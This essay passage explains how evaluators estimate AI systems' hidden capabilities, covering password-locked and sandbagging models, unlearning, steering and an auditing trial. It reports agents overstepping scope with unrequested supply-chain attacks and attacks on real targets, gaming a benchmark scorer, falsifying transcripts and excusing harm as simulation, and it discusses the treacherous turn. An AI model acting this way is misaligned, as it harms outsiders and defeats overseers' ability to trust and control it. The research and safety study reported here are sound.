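METR had to make a similar judgment about whether Sol could fully automate AI research, even though it had no robust time horizon for the model. It concluded that Sol could not do so and was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That conclusion is less certain than one based on a clean measurement. But OpenAI had to decide what to do with the model either way, and it would have had less to go on if METR had refused to estimate.

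## How evaluators estimate what a system could do

The head of operations can have the database agent attempt the yearly upgrade on a copy of the database. If it succeeds, it has shown that it can do the upgrade. If it fails, he still doesn't know whether it lacks the ability or was held back by something about the test, such as an unclear request or a missing tool.

Elicitation is the attempt to remove such obstacles. The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's measured performance and the best performance anyone could get from it, and it can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a finding by METR that on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a more recent example.

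### From better prompts to altered weights

Evaluators can try to close the gap in several ways, which differ a good deal in the access they need.

| Method | What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | The wording of the request and any solved examples in it | Permission to send the model requests |
| Scaffolds and tools | The software around the model | The same, plus a safe place for the agent to act |
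| More attempts and computing time | How often the model tries and how long it works | A larger budget and a way to recognise success |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | The weights, by training on correct examples | The weights or the supplier's fine-tuning service, and correct examples |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, by rewarding the model's own successes | Access to train the model, and a reliable way to score its answers |
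| Direct changes | Chosen weights, or the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes an input) | The weights, and computers to run them on |

When a prompt fails to raise a model's score, the evaluator learns little except that this prompt didn't work. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues told several models to answer badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then tried to recover their normal performance. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. An evaluator who had tried this method only on Mistral would have thought it useless. Prompts can also affect performance in ways nobody intended. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt,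 Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

When a new scaffold or tool doesn't help, the evaluator can often learn more from the record of the attempt than from the score. If the record shows that the agent abandoned the upgrade because it couldn't read the error log, the failure was evidence about the test rather than the agent, and the obvious next step is to give the agent the log.

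More attempts help if somebody can recognise a success. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that completes an upgrade 40% of the time will complete at least one of four attempts about 87% of the time. Even twenty failures in a row are reasonably compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

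Extra computing time has a different limit, which Liu's theoretical preprint *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) sets out formally. Suppose the agent has to decide whether two records belong to the same person, but can see only names and addresses. Records for a father and son who share a name and address would look the same to it as a true duplicate. However long it reasons, it can do no better than chance on such cases. A tool that looks up dates of birth would solve the problem. So if more time doesn't raise the score, the agent may be limited by its information rather than its ability to reason.

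### Why a test score is a lower bound

Let S(c) be a system's true success rate under conditions c, where the conditions include the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. Its best possible performance is the maximum of S(c) over all the conditions that count. Evaluators test only some of them, and the best of a few can't be better than the best of all:

max S(c) over tested conditions ≤ max S(c) over all conditions.

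The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's latent capability and the capability it has shown. A prompt that supplies the ability itself, such as one containing a complete upgrade script, doesn't count as evidence of latent capability.

Evaluators cannot test every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of just 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour and the best performance that evaluators find by varying the input are therefore only lower bounds on what some input could produce.

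A measured score can still be too high because the model cheated, had memorised the answers or got lucky. For example, if an evaluator tries 50 prompts on 100 tasks and the agent's true success rate is 40% with every prompt, the best prompt will score about 51% by chance, assuming the results are independent. The evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

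### Hiding an ability in order to look for it

When elicitation fails to reveal an ability, evaluators usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or they missed it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose abilities they already knew.

1. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.
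2. They measured its score with the password, which gave a ceiling, and without it, which gave a floor.
3. They tried to raise the score without using the password.
4. They compared the result with the ceiling.

The share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is

(score after elicitation − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If a model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, a method that raises its score to 65% without the password closes three quarters of the gap.

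Greenblatt and colleagues did this with models of about seven billion parameters, small even in 2024, on programming problems, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU. On tasks that needed a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a one-letter answer than from a worked solution. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even those with different passwords. But demonstrations from a subject that was never locked didn't help much.

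Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password, and adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude when testing it for dangerous skills, and they think their result weakens what anyone can conclude from such a test. Nobody can demonstrate a task that is beyond every available person and model, though a company can hire an engineer to demonstrate something like a database upgrade.

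Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model produce 640 answers, trained it on the 64 best, and repeated this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and fault-finding. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely got the answers right, which left few correct answers to reward.

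When training fails to raise a model's score, the result is hard to interpret. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 640 attempts has only about a 6% chance of containing a correct answer. Training can't reward correct answers that never appear, so the score stays flat whether the model lacks the ability or just shows it very rarely.

### A blind trial

Unlike real evaluators, the evaluators in that experiment knew that their models were hiding something. A system may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could recognise underperformance without being told where it was. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, collaborated on the project.

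One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test by at least ten percentage points, and the other three performed normally but had distracting behaviors, such as switching languages. A second team had to identify which models underperformed. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly classified all three normal ones as underperforming. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model, it classified two of the five correctly.

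The training did work as an elicitation method, though. A single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The team still misclassified models because training sometimes raised the normal models' scores too, so an increase didn't prove that a model had been hiding capability.

The reason for an agent's low first score matters a great deal to an evaluator deciding whether to trust it, but may not matter to one estimating what it could do, as long as training brings out the rest of its ability. The exercise also can't establish how often either kind of mistake would happen elsewhere, because it involved only ten models across a trial game and the main one, and a single team of evaluators.

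In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations from other tests didn't restore performance, which may explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned two password-locked versions of Mistral, which reached only 28% and 18%, whereas putting five solved examples in the prompt brought them to 58% and 51%. But the fine-tuning demonstrations came from MMLU, and the researchers who made the locked models had trained them to hide their knowledge on a different test. Niyigaba and colleagues also used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, far fewer than Greenblatt and colleagues had needed for multiple-choice questions. The weak result is probably evidence against fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of the wrong task, and much weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general.

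### Testing beyond the expected load

Engineers design buildings to bear loads several times greater than they expect. Che and colleagues propose testing AI models with a similar safety margin, by altering a model's weights or activations even if its users will only ever be able to send it text. They hope that these alterations bring out at least as much capability as any prompt would, giving a more cautious estimate of the harm the model could do.

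To test this, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They targeted biology knowledge that could also be used for harm. This gave them 65 models at various stages of unlearning, including one that others had already released. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that changed only the input and six that altered the model. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%.

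| Model | Unaided score | Best result from changing the input | Best result from altering the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| After representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| After erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| After tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who only prompted the second model would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about the subject. But at most 16 steps of fine-tuning on no more than 128 examples restored most of what it had known. The last method withstood fine-tuning better, but it also damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

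Che and colleagues compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best of the five input methods. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with an input method from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the researchers couldn't see. This is good evidence that fine-tuning usually brings out more capability than known input methods do, at least for models that have been through unlearning.

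Fine-tuning doesn't give an upper bound, however. It fell short of the private method on five models, and somebody may yet discover a better prompt. On the original model, which had not been through unlearning, the best input method also beat the best alteration, 75% to 71%. All the models descend from the same small one, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently.

A score after fine-tuning may be below what the original weights could do, but it may also be above, because fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Some of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning used biology papers, though such brief training can hardly have taught a whole subject.

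Whether an estimate is conservative also depends on the decision. A high estimate of what a model could do is cautious if the worry is harm, but optimistic for a manager who hopes the agent can handle the upgrade, because his agent hasn't been fine-tuned.

### Why steering failed and then worked

A model's activations at a given layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Activation steering moves that point in a chosen direction while the model is running, without changing the weights. Unlike fine-tuning, a handful of adjustments that stay the same for every question can hardly teach a model biology. If steering raises the model's biology score from near chance to near its old level, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already.

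Researchers have disagreed about whether steering works. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the 2025 study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities but steering failed, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and it recommended fine-tuning.

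Le and colleagues argue that the steering failed because of how it was done. The usual method adds a fixed amount to the activations. Theirs, which they call reference-grafting, finds the direction in which the activations differ most, on average, between a model performing normally and the same model underperforming. It then sets the model's position along that direction to its normal value. If h is the list of activations, v is a direction of length 1 and t* is the normal value, the new activations are

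h − (h · v)v + t*v.

The second term removes the model's current position along v and the third puts the normal one in its place.

In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved the position from −28 towards +68, accuracy stayed low at first and then rose steeply. The midpoint of the rise was at roughly +31, about 61% of the way along. Setting the position to zero, another common technique, moved it only 29% of the way and recovered about a quarter of the hidden performance. A modest push in the right direction could also fail because it doesn't go far enough.

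The choice of layers also mattered. In Llama-3-8B, grafting at five selected layers closed the entire gap, while grafting at every candidate layer closed 45% of it.

Across eleven password-locked models, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. (A figure above 100% means the model did better than it had with the password.) On models released by Hofstätter's team, Le and colleagues found that it recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral but only 44% in a version of Gemma. For code, it worked well on three models that specialise in programming but recovered only 39% of the gap on a general one. The claim that steering fails was therefore too broad, although Le and colleagues have refuted it mainly for multiple-choice questions.

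Le and colleagues' method has a serious limitation, which is that it needs examples of the model performing normally. Two to five pairs of examples can be enough, and they needn't come from the subject being tested. With examples from school science, Le and colleagues recovered about 90% of the hidden performance on hazardous knowledge. But they got those examples by running the model with its password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. When they had to find the normal value without the password, they recovered only about 28%. An evaluator with a few good demonstrations and permission to train the model still has good reason to follow Hofstätter's advice.

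Grafting also failed on models with a second layer of protection, called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activations each time the model runs. On one such model released by Hofstätter's team, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which multiple-choice answer the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and grafting had actually recovered 35%. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice score would have overestimated what the altered model could do.

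Niyigaba and colleagues intervened instead on attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text a model draws on as it processes each word. In the four models they studied, groups of heads that normally varied together did so less when the models were underperforming. They switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group, which raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU from 27% to 65% and Mistral-24B's from 24% to 53%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not help. When the models were answering honestly, switching off the selected heads lowered their scores by at most 1.25 percentage points, so these heads seem to have contributed a good deal to suppressing the models' knowledge but little to the knowledge itself.

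The results on password-locked models are less impressive. Niyigaba and colleagues wrote the first few words of the model's answer instead of using the password, and treated its behaviour after that as a substitute for normal performance. Training small adjustments to the chosen heads then brought the two locked Mistral models to about 52% each, but writing the first few words had already brought them to 57% and 50% without any changes to the heads. The method's best results, 58% and 53%, came from switching off the heads and putting five solved examples in the prompt, but the examples alone did almost as well.

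### Abilities that nobody planted

The main weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers had a way to measure the model's full ability. They used a password or an honest prompt, and could then calculate that a method recovered 94% of the gap. Evaluators have no password for the database agent, so if elicitation brings it to 70%, they can't tell whether that is all of its ability or half.

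Planted abilities may also be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which probably made the skill more accessible than one a model picks up incidentally. The lock was also a simple rule added at the end of training. According to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning changes a model's existing capabilities only slightly, and further fine-tuning can restore one that seems lost. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models with the lock in place from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

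Some natural abilities might be easier to bring out than planted ones. An agent that fails because it misread the request, for example, may need only a clearer request. But success with planted abilities can't establish how often evaluators miss natural ones. Failure is more informative, because if a team can't bring out an ability it knows is there, it has little reason to trust its methods when it doesn't know whether an ability exists.

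Without a password, evaluators also cannot easily tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it. To compare the two, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training the model on a behaviour for 100 steps while letting only a random fraction of its weights change, then training it again with all of them free to change. The evaluator divides the first score by the second.

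Suppose the agent scores 63% on upgrades after an evaluator trains a hundredth of its weights and 70% after the evaluator trains them all, a ratio of 0.9. A similar model that, as far as anyone knows, can't do upgrades has a ratio of 0.2. The agent needed much less change, which suggests that it already had most of the ability. But the comparison depends on the second model lacking the ability, and the evaluator has to establish that by testing, with all the usual difficulties. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for distinguishing teaching an ability from eliciting it. These methods could eventually make the evidence from fine-tuning easier to interpret.

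### When the scores level off

In practice, evaluators often have to estimate what a system could do from how its scores change as they put in more effort. Suppose the head of operations asks an engineer to find out how well the agent could handle database upgrades. The engineer prepares copies of 100 old databases and spends twice as long in total on each round as on the one before.

| Total effort | What she has added | Upgrades completed |
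|---|---|---|
| 1 day | A plain request | 40 |
| 2 days | A clearer prompt with a solved example | 55 |
| 4 days | A testing tool and access to error logs | 70 |
| 8 days | More computing time and many small changes | 71 |

The first score alone would have been a poor estimate, and at 55 or even 70 she would have had good reason to continue. The fourth round took as much work as the first three together and produced only one upgrade. If there were an easy way to reach 90, four days of competent searching would have had a fair chance of finding it, so the lack of progress is evidence that the agent's maximum isn't much above 71. That evidence is stronger if she tried methods that had worked on other agents than if she only made small wording changes to the prompt.

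With 100 upgrades and a success rate near 70%, chance alone produces a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the last result is reasonably compatible with a true success rate of roughly 62% to 80%. The fourth round could have improved the agent by several points without her being able to detect it.

The scores might also have levelled off because her methods share a blind spot. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven methods worked across the 65 models. If all eleven failed, that would therefore be much weaker evidence than eleven independent failures. Progress can also be sudden. In Le and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator who had moved the model's position a third of the way towards its normal value would have seen almost no improvement, and might have given up shortly before the accuracy jumped.

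Reading the 29 failures would help her more than another week of small changes. If 20 of them involve a date format that the testing tool misreads, fixing the tool might take the agent to 90. A single fix is less likely to raise the score that much if the failures have many unrelated causes. She could also try a different method, such as fine-tuning a copy of the agent on an expert's upgrades. If the score stayed near 71, she could be more confident in the estimate. If it rose to 90, she would have to work out how much of the increase came from skills the agent learned in training.

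An evaluator could check her skill at finding hidden abilities by having a colleague hide a known ability in another copy of the system and seeing whether she can find it. Success would show that her methods work on at least one hidden ability, though that ability may be unusually easy to find.

None of this would prove the estimate correct. Liu shows that if an agent never meets exactly the same case twice, no finite number of tests can rule out very different behaviour on untested cases, unless we assume it treats similar cases similarly. That assumption is usually reasonable for database upgrades. The engineer can tell the head of operations that the agent completes about 70% of upgrades like these with the tools she gave it, and that she would be surprised if a better prompt raised that to 90%.

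## Latent capability as a reason for caution

The engineer has estimated how well the database agent could do a useful job. The security officer would want her to use the same methods to find out how much damage it could do if nobody reviewed its work.

1. An agent with autonomy exposes other people to everything it could do with its access, including what it has never done.
2. People collect its track record while it leaves some of its abilities unused, or while something blocks them.
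3. A clean record therefore puts no upper limit on the harm the agent could do.

More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because even 300,000 corrected postcodes would reveal nothing about what the agent could do to the backups.

The conclusion is about how large the harm could be, not how likely it is. Anyone who wants to restrict an agent for this reason also has to claim that the harm is likely enough to matter, and most objections are to that claim.

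### Abilities missing from the record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in September, had broken in on every run it finished. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

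Customers had therefore been using GPT-6 Astra for about three months before AISI published this result. Their experience could hardly have revealed the ability, because the public version has safeguards against cyberattacks and AISI tested the model without those safeguards.

The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The mistake makes AISI's failed prediction a little less striking. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better scaffolding or a larger budget might improve them.

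Some AI behaviours appear only after long use. Before Anthropic let its staff use agents based on Claude Mythos Preview more widely, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had been worried about long tasks involving networked systems, which are hard to test thoroughly in a day.

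### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version of this problem that he called the treacherous turn. A weak AI system might cooperate because its operators could shut it down or change its goals if it didn't. Once it was strong enough to resist them, it would lose that reason to cooperate and begin to pursue its own goals. Until then, people might have seen accidents decline as systems became more capable, and reasonably concluded that more capable systems are safer.

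*Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that a weak system might cooperate because it gains more from trade than it could take by force. A simple calculation illustrates how such a system could change suddenly. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the system, a successful rebellion is worth 100, and a failed one costs it 50. If p is its chance of success, it does better by rebelling when

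100p − 50(1 − p) > 10,

which means when p is above 40%. At 5%, 20% or 39% it would behave perfectly. Its operators would see no gradual decline in its behaviour as its abilities grew.

A track record is nearly useless for detecting such a system. The database agent's 300 clean changes are good evidence that it isn't careless, but an agent waiting for a better opportunity would have produced the same record. If the company initially thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that its agent was waiting in this way, it should think the same after 300 or even 30,000 clean changes.

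Bostrom had in mind a system too powerful to stop, and no company's database agent is that powerful. However, an agent's opportunities can also increase when people give it more permissions. If an agent had behaved well only because the administrator reviewed its changes, it would begin to behave differently once the reviews stopped.

Under this reasoning, good behaviour leaves the probability unchanged, so a sceptic would be mistaken to object that it becomes grounds for suspicion. A sceptic could fairly object that no evidence could count against the reasoning if behaviour under observation were the only possible evidence, but evaluators can also examine a model's activations, or observe it when it has reason to think that nobody is checking. The scenario also assumes a lot about the system, including that it has lasting goals, understands its own position, and never reveals those goals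 while it is still weak, as a failed early attempt would.

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's tests of the model before its public release. AISI asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Language models simulated everything it could interact with, so its actions affected no one. AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers, filters designed to block attacks.

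GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the evaluation's scope in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

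Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is a good sign in an agent that works alone, but it doesn't protect anyone if the agent accepts an answer that no person has considered.

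The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't establish that Astra is more inclined to attack, because the rate of completed attacks also depends on how often attempts succeed. If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would produce almost exactly AISI's results. These attempt rates are invented, and AISI did find that Astra engaged in various unsanctioned activities more often. But the example shows how a tendency can go largely unnoticed until a model becomes able to act on it. This would look rather like a treacherous turn, even though the model had never hidden anything.

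In AISI's view, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such behaviour in the real world. The institute also designed the scenarios using what it knew of earlier incidents, and acknowledges that the problem of finding new kinds of failure is still unsolved.

### The Hugging Face incident

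In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

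These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They found that the agents had recognised the attack was outside their assignment. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score.

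Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks because of an unnoticed mistake. That makes the setting unusual, but agents in ordinary jobs also receive instructions they can't carry out. If all 300 of the database agent's changes were possible, its record contains no evidence about what it does when it gets an impossible request.

The incident is also evidence about what agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues report that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. An evaluator who had tested one agent at a time, however thoroughly, would have underestimated the group. A company that runs fifty copies of an agent can likewise underestimate what they can do together if it tests only one copy at a time.

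Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This complicates relying on demonstrated capability alone. If an agent can alter its own logs, the logs are weaker evidence of what it has done, so the company has to consider that latent ability before it can trust the track record.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

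None of this closely resembles Bostrom's scenario, because the agents didn't wait until nobody could stop them and seem to have been pursuing a better score rather than lasting power. The incident supports the officer's simpler claim that permission to do one job can expose outsiders to quite different actions.

### When a model recognises a test

Evidence about what a model tends to do is less useful if the model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this problem with OpenAI and published results in September 2025. During one training run, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The research also found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. The run was experimental and the models are now old, but the results suggest that training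 can make tests less informative even if nobody intends it to.

Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, because it might do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra's rate outside the test could therefore be lower than 29.2%. AISI had a chance to examine this explanation after an incident in its own tests.

In July 2026, some agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to carry out a supply-chain attack on a real software project.

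Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The researchers then edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate didn't fall. Mythos 5 may not have believed the new information. But if it had been honestly confused, it should sometimes have given bad reasons for thinking that a simulated target was real, and it never did. All its mistakes favoured carrying on with the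 attack, which suggests that its belief in a simulation was often an excuse.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because evaluators who dismissed every such case would be accepting a justification that Mythos 5 often gave on poor grounds.

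Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Asking the models may not settle this. When AISI studied cheating, every model it tested tried to cheat, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

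If every change requires approval, the database agent has plainer evidence that a person will look at its work. The company could let it make some changes without approval, on records that are easy to restore, and check them afterwards. If the agent skipped more checks or exceeded its instructions more often in these changes, the 300 reviewed ones would have been a poor guide to how it acts without approval.

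### Almost any useful system could do harm

The officer's argument seems to prove too much. If the possibility of harm were enough to justify restricting an agent, no useful agent would ever work alone, and neither would any surgeon or bookkeeper.

The best reply is that possible harm should count in proportion to its probability and size, and that restrictions have costs of their own. Suppose a restriction costs C a year and would prevent a loss of D that has probability p of happening in that year. If the company only wants to keep its average costs down, the restriction is worthwhile when

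p > C/D.

Suppose losing both the database and its backups would cost the company and its customers $5 million. Keeping the agent from deleting backups might take $500 worth of an administrator's time each year, which is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a loss is above one in 10,000. Reviewing every change might cost $50,000 a year, which is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1%. A vague worry could justify the first restriction but not the second.

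This also provides an answer to the critic who asks how likely a hidden ability must be before it counts. No single probability will do for every restriction. The officer can justify cheap, narrow limits with little evidence, but needs much better evidence for limits that would take away most of the agent's usefulness. The officer also has to name a particular harm, such as deleting the backups, so that the engineer can test whether the agent could cause it. (Developers' own thresholds for dangerous capability name particular harms too, and belong with safety policies.)

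The comparison with surgeons is only partly apt. Patients let surgeons operate although any surgeon could kill them, but people have long experience of how rarely surgeons do this, and a surgeon who did would face prison. A company has much less experience with a new model.

### Ability is not propensity

Trust in an agent seems to depend on whether it is likely to do harm, not on whether it could. People hire locksmiths who could burgle houses because they think them unlikely to do so. Models can differ greatly in how likely they are to do harm. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

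A more capable model may also be better behaved. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that Astra attacked more often than Sol, but the two results are compatible because a model could behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse in a cyber evaluation with its classifiers off. OpenAI, which has an interest in the favourable result, acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can establish.

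Serious incidents also seem to be rare across large numbers of runs. After Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 came from a single challenge, and the two counts use different definitions of an incident. Even so, the huge difference between them suggests that propensity depends heavily on the situation.

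The objection is correct that ability alone is a poor reason to restrict an agent. A company with good evidence of how its agent behaves in situations like those the agent will face should use that evidence, and may reasonably give a capable, well-behaved agent more freedom than a weaker one that ignores instructions.

But good evidence of this kind is hard to get. An agent's behaviour on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to what it will do with an impossible one, and the agent may behave better when it recognises a test. An agent with a tendency to attack may also complete few attacks until it is capable enough.

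If a well-behaved agent is easy to trick, other people can use any of its abilities for their own ends. For example, someone could plant an instruction in a customer's comment field, and the agent might carry it out. When the company is unsure how the agent will behave, it should therefore give more weight to what the agent could do.

### Tests without safeguards

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests what models can do by giving them access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions had attacked real targets. Customers can't buy Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the configurations AISI was using during the July incident.

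The instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI notes that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but hadn't given them explicit rules for using the internet. In the incidents Anthropic reviewed, the evaluators had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An employee would likewise deserve less blame for ignoring a fire alarm if her manager had told her it was only a drill.

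The objection is a good reason not to treat 29.2% as the rate at which a customer's agent will attack someone. AISI points out that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. But the tests were meant to measure what a model attempts when nothing intervenes, not to estimate that rate. The results therefore show how much depends on the safeguards, which is worth knowing even if the safeguards have always worked.

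Unclear instructions can't fully explain the attacks either, because Astra still completed some after AISI made the scope explicit, and Mythos 5 attacked after reading that its target was real. Besides, people who deploy agents often give unclear instructions.

A filter against cyberattacks might also do nothing to protect the database. A command that merges 10,000 records is normal maintenance if the records are duplicates, but it would badly damage the data if they aren't, and it doesn't look like an attack in either case. The database depends instead on the company's own safeguards, such as backups and limits on how many records the agent can change at once.

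### Limiting power instead

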